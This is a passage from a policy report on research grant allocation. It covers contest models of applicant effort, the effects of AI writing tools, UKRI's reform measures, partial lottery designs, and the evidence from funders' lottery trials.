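| 20% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

As the success rate falls, the funded projects get better, but the waste rises faster. When winners also gain prestige and the funder pays for only one project in five, the contest takes slightly more from science than the grants add. Gross and Bergstrom did not base these values on data, so the trend matters more than the exact figures.

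In this model, an AI tool that halved the work of writing every proposal would save applicants no effort. They would write stronger proposals until they were working as hard as before, because the prize would still be worth the same. There is some evidence that this happens. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. But real proposals can only be improved so far. Once applicants can produce a flawless draft in an afternoon, they may spend less time on each one, although the funder will then learn less from the writing.

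Applicants who can test drafts on a copy of the judge could waste even more effort on proposals. Gross and Bergstrom found that noisy panels discourage the best applicants from putting in excessive effort, since a slightly stronger proposal barely changes their chances. An applicant who can check each draft has less reason to stop revising.

### Applicant days per award

The time applicants spend per award is the time per proposal divided by the award rate. The table uses assumed writing times to show what could happen if applications doubled in a competition with 100 awards.

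| Applications | Days per proposal | Applicant days per award | Reviews needed, at three each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 3,000 |

If the number of applications doubles, applicants as a group save time only if the writing time for each falls by more than half, and the reviewers' workload doubles either way. At UKRI, where the award rate fell from 36 to 19 per cent, applicants would break even with a cut of 47 per cent. AI writing tools can therefore save applicants time while making the shortage of reviewers worse, which gives funders another reason to turn to an AI judge.

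### UKRI's eight measures

Some funders have responded by restricting AI help. Since 2025, NIH has refused applications that AI has substantially developed, a kind of rule that Rees and Wilsdon call impossible to enforce. UKRI, which wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, announced a different approach in September 2026. It is bringing together eight measures from October:

- limits on applications to calls that it expects to be very popular
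- larger and longer awards for government priorities
- more freedom for staff to choose how to assess each call
- in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals
- a test of triage by UKRI staff
- a trial of weighted criteria, to balance excellence against the aims of a call
- a trial of AI assessment on past applications

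### Limits on applications

The argument for limiting submissions is that researchers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* calls the "Scientist's Dilemma". Each researcher does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, but if everyone submitted fewer, they would have about the same chance of funding and more time for research.

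UKRI usually limits applications per institution, not per person. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) gives the example of a doctoral training scheme that let each organisation lead only one application. Such limits move some of the selection to universities, which may have less experience of it and may add their own biases.

Whether a cap saves time depends on how universities choose who applies. Suppose 1,000 researchers want to apply to the competition with 100 awards, a full proposal takes 15 days, and the cap allows 500 applications. If everyone writes a two-day summary and only the chosen 500 write full proposals, the total is 95 days per award instead of 150. If universities ask for full drafts before choosing, the total is still 150. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a similar short first stage in 2012, but applicants' total workload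 barely fell and the divisions later dropped it.

Funders can also restrict resubmissions so that applicants don't resubmit weak proposals every year. Such rules are common, as Salmon notes, but they can be very controversial. The European Research Council tightened its rules on reapplying in 2026 and partly retreated after an outcry.

A ban on reapplying is fairer when the scores behind it are more accurate. Suppose everyone whose proposal scores in the bottom half has to wait a year. With three reviewers as reliable as UKRI's, about 10 of the 100 best projects in a field of 500 would face a ban. With an LLM as accurate as the best one in the UKRI study, about 29 would. Applicants who test their proposals on a similar model would also know when they were at risk and could revise before submitting, so the ban would mostly affect those who didn't. A funder that uses an AI for triage should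 therefore not let the AI's score alone stop anyone from reapplying.

Larger awards reduce the number of competitions, but in the contest model people put more effort into competing for a bigger prize. Larger awards also suit some fields better than others. Hetan Shah, the chief executive of the British Academy, said at an event Salmon covered that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences.

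### Interviews and distributed peer review

Interviews are useful because they are hard to fake. An applicant can use AI to prepare, but still has to explain in person why a trial needs 120 patients or what will happen if recruitment is slow. Interviewing only shortlisted applicants would also limit the time required. Half-hour interviews with 200 applicants would take a four-person panel 400 hours in total, while giving 1,000 proposals three one-hour reviews each would take about 3,000. But interviews reveal who the applicant is and may reward confident speakers, so the panel should ask about the plan and avoid scoring the performance. UKRI gave no trial results for interviews when it announced the measure.

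Distributed peer review handles growth in applications more directly, because every new applicant is also a new reviewer. If each applicant reviews six proposals, each proposal gets six reviews, however many people apply. If the reviewers were as reliable as UKRI's usual ones, the average of six scores would have a reliability of about 0.65, compared with 0.49 for three.

Distributed review also requires more work from people who submit more proposals. At a webinar in June 2026, Rees warned that with AI agents "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero", as Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports. Under this system, someone who submitted ten AI-written proposals would have to write 60 reviews. UKRI calls its trials of distributed review promising, and they greatly shortened the wait for decisions.

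One risk of distributed review is that applicants will mark down their rivals. Lowering six people's scores would rarely change an applicant's own result in a field of 1,000, but the temptation is greater in a small competition. A more serious risk is that applicants will have an LLM write their reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews at a large machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Another conference rejected 497 papers after it caught reviewers using LLMs when they had agreed not to. A funder that chooses distributed review to keep people in charge could still get many of its scores from a few similar models.

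### Testing an AI judge on proposals written for it

UKRI's trial of AI assessment is a sensible first step, but it uses past applications, which were written for people. The AI will probably never judge proposals better than it does in this trial, because future applicants will have a reason to tailor their proposals to it.

UKRI could add a second round in which a team of researchers gets the AI judge, some of the rejected applications, and a week to raise the applications' scores without changing the projects. If the team moved many of them above the funding line, UKRI would know not to rely on the AI's scores for real decisions, even if they had closely matched the original scores.

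## How partial lotteries work, and when they beat ranking

When funders rank proposals, a tenth of a point can decide who gets a grant, so applicants have a reason to tailor their proposals to the judge. A partial lottery weakens that incentive because the funder draws lots among proposals that pass a quality screen, so a slightly higher score often makes no difference.

### The main designs

In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) sort lotteries by how much they leave to chance. The table shows the three kinds they found in use. They knew of no funder that drew lots among all eligible applicants without peer review.

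| Design | Who enters the draw | Funders that have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Draw above a floor | Every proposal that reviewers consider good enough to fund | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |
| Draw in a band | Good proposals that rank below the ones the panel funds outright | Volkswagen Foundation, Novo Nordisk Foundation |
| Tie-breaker | Only proposals that tie at the funding line | Research Council of Norway, Britain's Natural Environment Research Council |

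In Feliciani and colleagues' simulations, using a draw to break ties gave much the same results as ordinary peer review. A German scheme holds the draw first, and reviewers read only the applications drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* notes that this lets the funder fix the number of reviews in advance.

Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20 grants. It funds the top 10, rejects the bottom 60, and draws lots among the 30 in between for the remaining 10 grants. Each of those 30 has a one-in-three chance. If the funder had followed the ranking alone, numbers 11 to 20 would have won and numbers 21 to 40 would have lost.

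The next table uses the noise model to estimate how much the draw lowers the merit of funded proposals, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that each proposal has three reviewers as reliable as UKRI's. Merit is in standard deviations above the average applicant. The last column shows the gap in success rates between two halves of the applicants when reviewers mark one half down by 0.3 standard deviations for a reason unrelated to merit.

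| How the funder awards 20 grants | Average merit of winners | Gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 by score | 0.98 | 8.3 points |
| Top 10 outright, 10 drawn from the next 30 | 0.86 | 7.3 points |
| All 20 drawn from the top 40 | 0.68 | 5.8 points |
| All 20 drawn from all 100 | 0 | 0 |

The draw among 30 proposals reduces both the advantage in merit and the gap by 12 per cent. Drawing all 20 grants from the top 40 reduces both by about 30 per cent. A draw weakens the influence of scores as a whole, so it reduces the effects of the reviewers' knowledge and their prejudice in roughly equal proportion. A funder that can reduce the bias directly, for example by hiding names, should do that first.

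### The Swiss method

In that example, the funder simply chose to put 30 proposals in the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation calculates the number from the scores. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method, and the foundation introduced it in 2022, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*. It has four steps:

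1. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality from the panel's scores, allowing for how strict each panel member usually is.
2. The model estimates the chance that each proposal is better than each of its rivals. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the chances that each rival is better. If proposal A has a 70 per cent chance of being better than B and a 90 per cent chance of being better than C, its expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4.
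3. The funder draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
4. Around each expected rank, the model puts a range that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true rank. Proposals whose range crosses the line go into a draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship proposals from February 2020. The medical panel discussed 14 proposals and had money for seven. The method funded five outright, rejected five, and put the other four in a draw for the last two places. It recommended a similar draw in science and engineering, but none in biology, the humanities or the social sciences.

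The draws are small partly because of the 50 per cent range, which Heyard and colleagues call a "political choice" to keep the groups small. A 95 per cent range would cross the line for many more proposals.

In simulations with 50 proposals and 10 panel members, the method's rankings had about 14 per cent less squared error than rankings by average score. That improvement comes from the statistical model, so a funder could get it without using a lottery.

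Any draw with a fixed cut-off creates new points where a small difference in rank sharply changes an applicant's chance. In the 20-grant example, falling from 10th to 11th place cuts the chance from 100 to 33 per cent, and falling from 40th to 41st cuts it from 33 per cent to zero. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on reviews from the Swiss funder and two machine-learning conferences, and found that changing a single review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

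They suggest making the odds rise steadily with the score. If scores were evenly spaced, the funder with 20 grants could still fund the top 10 outright and lower the odds by five percentage points per place after that, from 97.5 per cent for number 11 to 2.5 per cent for number 30. This is harder to explain to applicants than a simple draw, but one generous review would no longer change anyone's chances much.

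### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Like a lottery, it departs from the ranking, but a reviewer chooses the proposal rather than leaving it to chance. Funders hope that the lone supporter has noticed something that the average score hides. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

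Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Each selection rule picked extra papers equal in number to 10 per cent of those the conference had accepted that year. The rejected papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from all the rejected papers. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the random draw.

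Real reviewers may know things that they don't express in their scores, and average citations are a poor guide to rare breakthroughs. Wang also could find no citation record for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers. Still, the result is evidence against golden tickets and against drawing lots from a very wide pool, because the average scores were informative even among rejected papers.

### When a draw loses little, or gains

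Uncertainty about merit does not by itself justify a lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder trusts its estimates of how likely each proposal is to be good, some fixed set of proposals will do at least as well on average as a lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average over the sets it might pick, and an average can't be higher than the best of them.

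A lottery can help a funder that doesn't trust its estimates of quality. Suppose it has one grant and two proposals that its reviewers can't separate. Picking one could mean picking the worse one every time this happens, while a coin toss gives the better one an even chance, whichever it is. Goldberg and colleagues' method extends this to whole competitions. It treats each proposal's quality as a range, such as from its lowest score to its highest, and sets the odds to fund as many of the best proposals as possible in the worst case those ranges allow.

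A draw loses little when scores near the funding line contain little information, as Fang and colleagues found for NIH grants. In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) note that only the top 2 per cent of scores stood out in that analysis. They suggest funding the few proposals that all reviewers consider outstanding and drawing lots among the other strong ones.

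Wang describes a case that supports the same conclusion. Extra government money let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that ranked below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff. However, the extra grants had smaller budgets, which may have raised this figure, since small grants often produce more per dollar.

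A draw also saves reviewers' time. The UK Metascience Unit, quoted by Goldberg and colleagues, says panellists can "agree to disagree" about proposals near the cutoff and leave the choice to chance.

The saving for applicants could be larger. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, an even chance of a grant justifies only half as much work as a certain grant, and the standard for entering the draw is lower than for winning outright. The wasted work per grant therefore depends on the share of proposals that qualify for the draw, regardless of how many of them win.

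In their example with a perfectly accurate panel, funding the best 20 per cent of projects brings a gain of 0.21 per grant after subtracting the waste. If the best 40 per cent enter a lottery and half of them win, the average funded project is worth less, but the waste falls by more, so the net gain rises to 0.27. Funding the best proposals outright would bring back some of the waste, because applicants would compete for those places.

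These savings depend on applicants working less, and Gigerenzer and colleagues report that in pilot studies they did not. AI writing tools also weaken the case for a lottery. If a good proposal takes an afternoon to write, a lottery saves less effort, and people can improve their chances by submitting several. If each proposal has a one in three chance, someone with three in the draw has about a 70 per cent chance of winning at least one grant. A funder that draws lots should therefore limit each person to one entry.

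A draw can also add variety, because it sometimes funds projects that every panel would have ranked just below the funding cutoff. It doesn't help unusual ideas that fail the quality screen.

### Equal claims and bad reasons

Some philosophers defend lotteries as fair, whatever their effect on results. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are alike in every way that matters. John Broome argues that both have a claim to it, and that handing it to one would override the other's claim. A lottery at least gives each of them a real chance of getting it. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve none, so he favours lotteries in which stronger claims get better odds. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, also argues that lotteries are fair because they give each person an equal chance, which stands in for that person's equal claim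 to the good.

This argument is weaker for research grants than for kidneys. A funder pays for research mainly to benefit people other than the applicant, and it doesn't owe the applicant money the way a hospital may owe a patient treatment. The argument is stronger for fellowships that can make or end a career.

Peter Stone's defence of lots depends less on what applicants are owed. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, argues that a lottery's fairness depends partly on the intentions of whoever runs it. In a later book, he says that lots have a "sanitizing effect" because they prevent bad reasons, such as favouritism, from influencing a decision. Lots also exclude good reasons, so Stone recommends them when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones, according to *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

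In the 20-grant example, the draw reduced the influence of both bias and merit by about an eighth. By Stone's test, the funder should ask whether reducing the influence of bias matters more than reducing the influence of merit. Two funders with the same set of scores could reach different answers if one is awarding small exploratory grants and the other is funding a single large clinical trial.

Bad reasons can also affect who enters the draw. The philosopher Jamie Shaw therefore considers lotteries that skip the sorting stage and lotteries that give proposals different odds.

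### Do lots abandon responsibility or ignore merit?

A funder that draws lots still chooses the quality floor, the size of the pool and the odds, and it can defend all three in public, although critics say it gives up its responsibility to choose. A panel also relies on chance, without admitting it, when it separates the 20th proposal from the 21st on a difference smaller than the noise in its scores.

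The funder still owes the losers a reason. Spiekermann, in *Good Reasons for Losers*, argues that an equal chance beforehand is enough only if the result could also easily have gone the other way. A real draw meets that condition, so the funder can honestly tell the 20 who lost it that they were unlucky. The 60 applicants who never reached the draw need an explanation of their scores.

A lottery ignores real differences in merit if the pool is wide. In the 20-grant example, the proposal ranked 18th has only about a 55 per cent chance of being better than the one ranked 23rd, so choosing between them at random loses little. But the proposal ranked 11th has about a 75 per cent chance of being better than the one ranked 40th, and the lottery gives them the same odds. Narrowing the pool or giving higher-ranked proposals better odds would solve most of this problem.

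Another worry is that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly. The 2019 opinion article *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent* finds this highly convincing. Gross and Bergstrom assume that a third of the lost effort would have improved the research, and they count losing the rest as a benefit.

Lotteries also face political resistance. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, thought few funders had tried them because agency staff and politicians found the idea unpalatable.

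### Randomising an AI's decisions

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply Broome's argument to AI. A model may underrate someone because its training data included few similar people, and if many organisations use the same model, they will all turn that person down. Jain and colleagues argue that a draw gives such people a chance.

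They accept that some draws would be unfair. In an example they adapt from Brad Hooker, one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with a kidney and the other has a 1 per cent chance. If a lottery gave the kidney to the second patient, the first would have good reason to complain. They therefore suggest leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant separately.

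Researchers tested a partial draw on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year. The imagined programme had places for a quarter of the people. Giving all the places to those with the highest predicted risk reached the right people about 63 per cent of the time. Giving out half the places this way and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cut-off reduced that accuracy by only 0.8 per cent.

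Jain and colleagues tested a version that draws lots only where models disagree. They trained 11 models on different halves of the data, gave a place to everyone all 11 selected, and gave the others odds based on how many models had selected them. With one type of model, this randomised about a third of the places and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A funder could do the same with several LLMs, but if the models all make the same mistake about a proposal, they will agree and that decision won't be randomised.

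Draws are most useful when many funders share an AI. In the earlier example, where ten funders shared one AI as accurate as a panel of three, all ten rejected 44 per cent of the best fifth of proposals. If each funder instead funded the top 10 per cent outright and held its own draw among the next 30 per cent, giving each a one-in-three chance, that share would fall to about 19 per cent.

### AI scores in place of lots

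Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might use AI scores in some cases where they now draw lots. Their best LLM matched reviewers' choice between two proposals only slightly more often than chance, but that would still be a small improvement on a lottery.

In the 20-grant example, if an LLM as accurate as theirs chose 10 of the 30 proposals in the middle group, the chosen proposals would have an average merit of 0.73 under the noise model, compared with 0.49 for a draw. Following the reviewers' ranking would give about the same average as using the LLM. A second opinion is especially useful among proposals that the first judges scored similarly. But this calculation assumes that the LLM's errors are unrelated to the reviewers', and it counts the prejudices they share as merit.

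Using an AI to break ties also creates two problems that a draw avoids. Applicants can tailor their wording to the AI, and funders that use the same model will reject the same people. An AI tie-breaker therefore makes most sense when the funder has tested its model for bias and gaming and few other funders use that model.

A funder could also combine a lottery with the AI's judgment by giving the 15 proposals the AI prefers a one-in-two chance and the other 15 a one-in-six chance, which still awards 10 grants on average. If the AI's preferred projects turned out no better than the rest, the funder could return to equal odds.

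### Funding low-scored proposals to find errors

A funder usually sees results only from the projects it pays for, so it can't tell how many good ones its AI allocator rejects. It could find out by funding a few low-scored proposals at random.

Suppose a funder has 500 proposals and 100 grants. It funds the top 90 and chooses the other 10 by lottery from the remaining 410, after removing any that would be unsafe or impossible to carry out. Several years later, reviewers judge which projects succeeded, without knowing which ones were chosen by lottery. If two of the 10 lottery projects succeeded, the best estimate is that 20 per cent of the low-scored projects, or about 82, would have succeeded if funded.

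With only ten projects, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. If the funder did this for five years and 10 of the 50 projects succeeded, the range would narrow to between 10 and 34 per cent. The funder could then compare that range with the success rate of the top 90. If 60 per cent of those succeeded, the scores would be helping the funder choose better projects. If only 22 per cent did, the funder would have little reason to trust the allocator.

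The choice has to be random, because low-scored proposals picked by hand are not typical. But the odds don't have to be equal. The funder could draw five proposals from the 100 just below the line and five from the other 310. Each success in the first group would then stand for 20 proposals and each in the second for 62. This gives more information about near misses, where a small change in the funding line would matter.

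The more accurate the allocator's scores are, the more the test lowers the merit of the funded projects. If the scores were as accurate as three UKRI reviewers, the 10 projects from the draw would have an average merit about 0.2 standard deviations below that of all applicants, while the 10 they displaced would have been about 0.6 above it. If the scores were unrelated to merit, the test would not be expected to lower the merit of the funded projects.

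A draw among proposals near the funding line can also help measure how much difference the money makes. The winners and losers in a fair draw differ only by chance, so if the winners later produce more, funding is probably the reason.

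## What funders found when they drew lots

Funders have drawn lots for research grants since 2013, mostly in small schemes for early or risky ideas. They have learned a fair amount about how a lottery changes who applies, but very little about whether it leads to better or worse research.

### How much the draw decides

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to try a lottery. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for health research that could change how a field thinks. Three panel members read each six-page anonymous proposal and vote on whether the idea is viable and potentially transformative. Proposals with at least two yes votes enter the draw, which staff run with Excel's random number function.

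The British Academy's Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 for work in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, the Academy's Fellows have checked each proposal against a quality threshold, and those that pass go into a draw. A German foundation's Freiraum scheme, which funds new ideas in university teaching, holds the draw before the review. In 2024 it received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters and randomly selected 500 applicants to write full proposals for review.

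The table shows how much of the selection each lottery did.

| Scheme | Rejected by reviewers before the draw | Chance in the draw | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants, 2013–19 | 78% | 65% | 14% |
| British Academy, 2025–26 | About 40% | About 32% | 19% |
| Freiraum, 2024 | None | 9% | 2.5% |

In New Zealand the panel did most of the choosing, rejecting 308 of 394 proposals. Of the remaining 86, 56 were funded. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money for every proposal that passed, so the draw did not affect which ones were funded. The British Academy row combines the Academy's figures of 244 grants from about 1,200 applications with its earlier report that around 60 per cent of applications pass the threshold.

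The Volkswagen Foundation ran the most informative test through "Experiment!", a scheme that paid up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that, from 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then put every proposal the jury considered good enough into a drum, including the jury's own choices, and drew the same number at random. This gave it two groups of projects from the same pool, one chosen by experts and one by chance.

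The Swiss National Science Foundation's draws are much smaller. On average, the draw in its 2020 medical test would have changed only one of the seven winners. A draw this small can hardly change the mix of grantees. The foundation also does not seem to have published an evaluation of what its lottery winners went on to do.

### Time and money

When Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants, 75 per cent said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent applying, 16 per cent said they spent less time and 5 per cent said they spent more. The median applicant spent 10 days on a six-page proposal. It makes sense that the lottery saved most of them no time, because they still had to persuade a panel that rejects nearly four out of five proposals.

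The British Academy expects its lottery to save applicants work, and the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says it has reduced the burden on reviewers. Neither has given figures for hours saved. Applications have risen by about 70 per cent, so total reviewing time has fallen only if checking a proposal against the threshold takes at least 40 per cent less time than the old review did.

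The largest estimated saving comes from Freiraum. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million in people's time, compared with €13.13 million if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. The second figure depends on a survey that asked applicants to guess whether they would have written a full proposal without the draw, and only about 16 per cent of them started it.

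The number of applicants has little effect on reviewers' time but does affect applicants' time, so the paper is only partly right when it suggests that the burden depends little on how many people apply. Each outline took the applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours, so 6,033 outlines took roughly 65,000 hours. The 461 full proposals took about 33,000 hours to write and under 3,000 to review. Nearly two-thirds of the work therefore went into outlines, and more than nine in ten outlines lost in the draw.

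### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that Asian and Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards from 11 to 17 per cent. Black and Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3 to 4 per cent, and their share of awards from 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the increase in awards to these groups therefore came from more of their members applying, not from higher success rates.

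Other figures suggest that success rates changed too. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that non-white researchers' share of applications rose from 25 to 35 per cent and their share of awards from 19 to 34 per cent. They had been winning much less often than other applicants, and in these figures the gap nearly disappeared. The two sets of numbers cover different groups and perhaps different rounds, so it is unclear how much the draw contributed.

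Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, thinks the lottery encouraged applications from people who had previously ruled themselves out. The published figures do not include the number of first-time applicants, but the Academy has funded researchers at universities it had rarely or never supported before, such as Abertay and Northampton.

In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the Academy's small grants with its postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, which did not switch to a lottery, to separate the lottery's effect from wider trends. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every group they examined, but disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

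This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the lottery began in the same year ChatGPT came out. AI may help more with a short application for £10,000 than with a fellowship application that depends heavily on the applicant's record. If so, some of those 500 applicants would have applied even without the lottery.

The best evidence on whether a draw reduces bias comes from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC). In 2023 it replaced two older schemes with one that funds the top-rated proposals and can draw lots among the next tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found that the gap in success rates between white applicants and those from other ethnic groups, which favoured white applicants, fell from about 16 percentage points under the old schemes to about 9 under the new one. Chance could have produced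 a change of that size. Only about 60 of the new scheme's 605 applicants were from ethnic minorities, so one more grant would have raised their success rate by nearly 2 points.

NERC also calculated the results of other possible draws. A typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so some of the apparent improvement was luck. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have narrowed the gap only slightly, because most of it came from the scores used to decide which proposals were fundable.

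At the Volkswagen Foundation, women won one in six grants before the lottery and one in four afterwards. The jury didn't see applicants' names in either period, so the draw can't have raised women's share by stopping reviewers from reacting to names. Knoke's explanation is that lots favoured early-career researchers, more of whom are women. The rise could also be due to chance. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) gives yearly totals that add up to 67 grants before the change and 117 after it. With so few grants, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

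In Freiraum, women's share of awards rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2023 and 2024. But in 2022 the foundation closed the portal after receiving 600 proposals, which favoured people who could write one at short notice. The comparison suggests that a draw is fairer than first come, first served, and it is weak evidence of how a draw compares with ordinary peer review. The increase in women's share would also not have been statistically significant in a standard two-sided test.

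### What kind of project wins

DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the Volkswagen lottery funded more projects in small subject areas. Shah told Times Higher Education that the British Academy's lottery had funded more ideas that "go against the stream". Neither account includes a measure of how novel the projects were.

Drawing lots might not lead researchers to propose bolder projects. In the New Zealand survey, 69 per cent said the lottery did not affect how they approached or wrote their application. Among Volkswagen grantees, 84 per cent thought partial lotteries encouraged risky applications, but the evaluators surveyed only people who had won.

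The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has drawn lots since 2019 in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants for radically new research. It hides applicants' names, has an international jury decide which proposals are fundable, draws the winners from those, and tells everyone in advance that failure is acceptable. Technopolis, using surveys and interviews among other methods, concluded in its *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026) that this combination works best in a dedicated programme for risky research. FWF describes the programme as highly effective and plans improvements if its 2027–29 budget allows. Because FWF introduced these features together, the programme's success doesn't show what the lottery added.

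The Volkswagen Foundation could test whether a lottery funds more unusual projects by using proposals it already has. It could apply the keyword measure from Boudreau and colleagues' study to compare the novelty of the proposals its jury chose with that of the proposals drawn by lot. If the drawn projects were more unusual, the lottery would be the reason, because both groups came from the same pool.

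### What the projects produced

When the Volkswagen Foundation compared its two groups, sixty per cent of the projects in each had led to publications, and the number of patent applications did not differ. DORA adds that the effects on later funding and careers were very similar.

That is reassuring, but with only 50 to 60 projects in each group, the true difference in the share that published could plausibly be as large as 18 percentage points in either direction. The projects chosen by lot had also passed two rounds of screening before the draw, so the result doesn't support drawing lots among all applicants.

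New Zealand's draw allowed a comparison between applicants who won it and those who passed the panel but lost the draw. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published about 5 per cent less and received about 6 per cent more citations. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the true effect on publications could be anywhere from a third fewer to 39 per cent more.

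The grants may still have been useful, since the study was small and research that might change a field could take longer than four years to produce results. But the result suggests that early publication counts are a poor way to compare selection methods. If winning NZ$150,000 makes no visible difference to how much people publish, the difference between a project chosen by a jury and one drawn by lot will be even harder to see.

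There is even less evidence on larger grants. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation planned a three-year trial on grants of $500,000 and $800,000, which made up about a tenth of its research project funding, according to The Scientist's *A Randomized Approach to Awarding Grants*. It does not seem to have published the results. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to see what its two-year grants produced.

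### What researchers think of lotteries

In New Zealand, 63 per cent of the 126 applicants who answered the survey found the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not. For other kinds of grant, 40 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. Several said they would support a lottery only if the funder first removed weak proposals and funded outstanding ones.

People's own results affected their answers. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78 per cent of winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44 per cent of those the panel had rejected. Overall, 55 per cent of respondents from these years approved, but winners were much more likely to respond. If all groups had responded at the same rate, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Of the 50 respondents from 2019, who did not yet know their results, 74 per cent approved.

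Freiraum applicants were evenly split, with 50 per cent preferring a draw before review and 48 per cent the conventional approach. They liked the reduced workload, but only 35 per cent thought the draw was fairer and 25 per cent expected it to fund better projects. Reviewers were also divided, 52 to 48 per cent. These surveys covered only people involved in the schemes, and there seems to be little evidence on what the wider public thinks.

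Winners don't seem to hide that they won by lot, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Knoke reports that most Volkswagen grantees saw no stigma in it, and one professor said it made no real difference at his university. Dagmar Simon, one of the evaluators, thinks this is because the foundation is so well known, and that people might look down on a lottery grant from a smaller funder. A better test would check whether winners mention the draw on their CVs and whether hiring committees value these grants less.

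A draw may also make losing easier to accept. Shah says that early-career researchers who passed the British Academy's threshold but lost in the draw felt more comfortable telling their departments that they had lost. The Academy tells them that their proposals were fundable and that the only problem was a lack of money.

### A trial that would settle it

To test whether a lottery leads to worse projects than a panel, a funder could randomly split the proposals that pass its threshold in half. A panel would choose the winners in one half, and the funder would draw lots in the other, with the same number of grants in each. Several years later, experts who didn't know how each project was chosen would judge the results.

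If 70 per cent of the panel's choices succeeded and 60 per cent of the drawn projects did, the funder would need about 350 grants in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly three rounds at the British Academy's current size. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12 rounds.

The trial would not show how the lottery changes who applies, because applicants would write their proposals before knowing which half they were in. To measure that, the funder could randomly choose half of its subject areas to use a lottery, announce the choice before anyone applies, and swap the two halves the following year.

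The British Academy could also test how well rankings predict results without giving up its lottery. Its assessors could rank all the proposals that pass the threshold, seal the ranking and hold the draw as usual. If the winners they had ranked highly did no better than the other winners, the Academy would know that it loses little by drawing lots. It could also seal an AI's ranking and see whether that predicted results better than the assessors' ranking. Because neither ranking would affect the draw, the funded projects would be a fair sample of all the proposals above the threshold.

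Funders would learn more from lottery trials if they all measured the same outcomes. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, describes work on a standard set, including the number of applications, project quality and the time applicants and reviewers spend.
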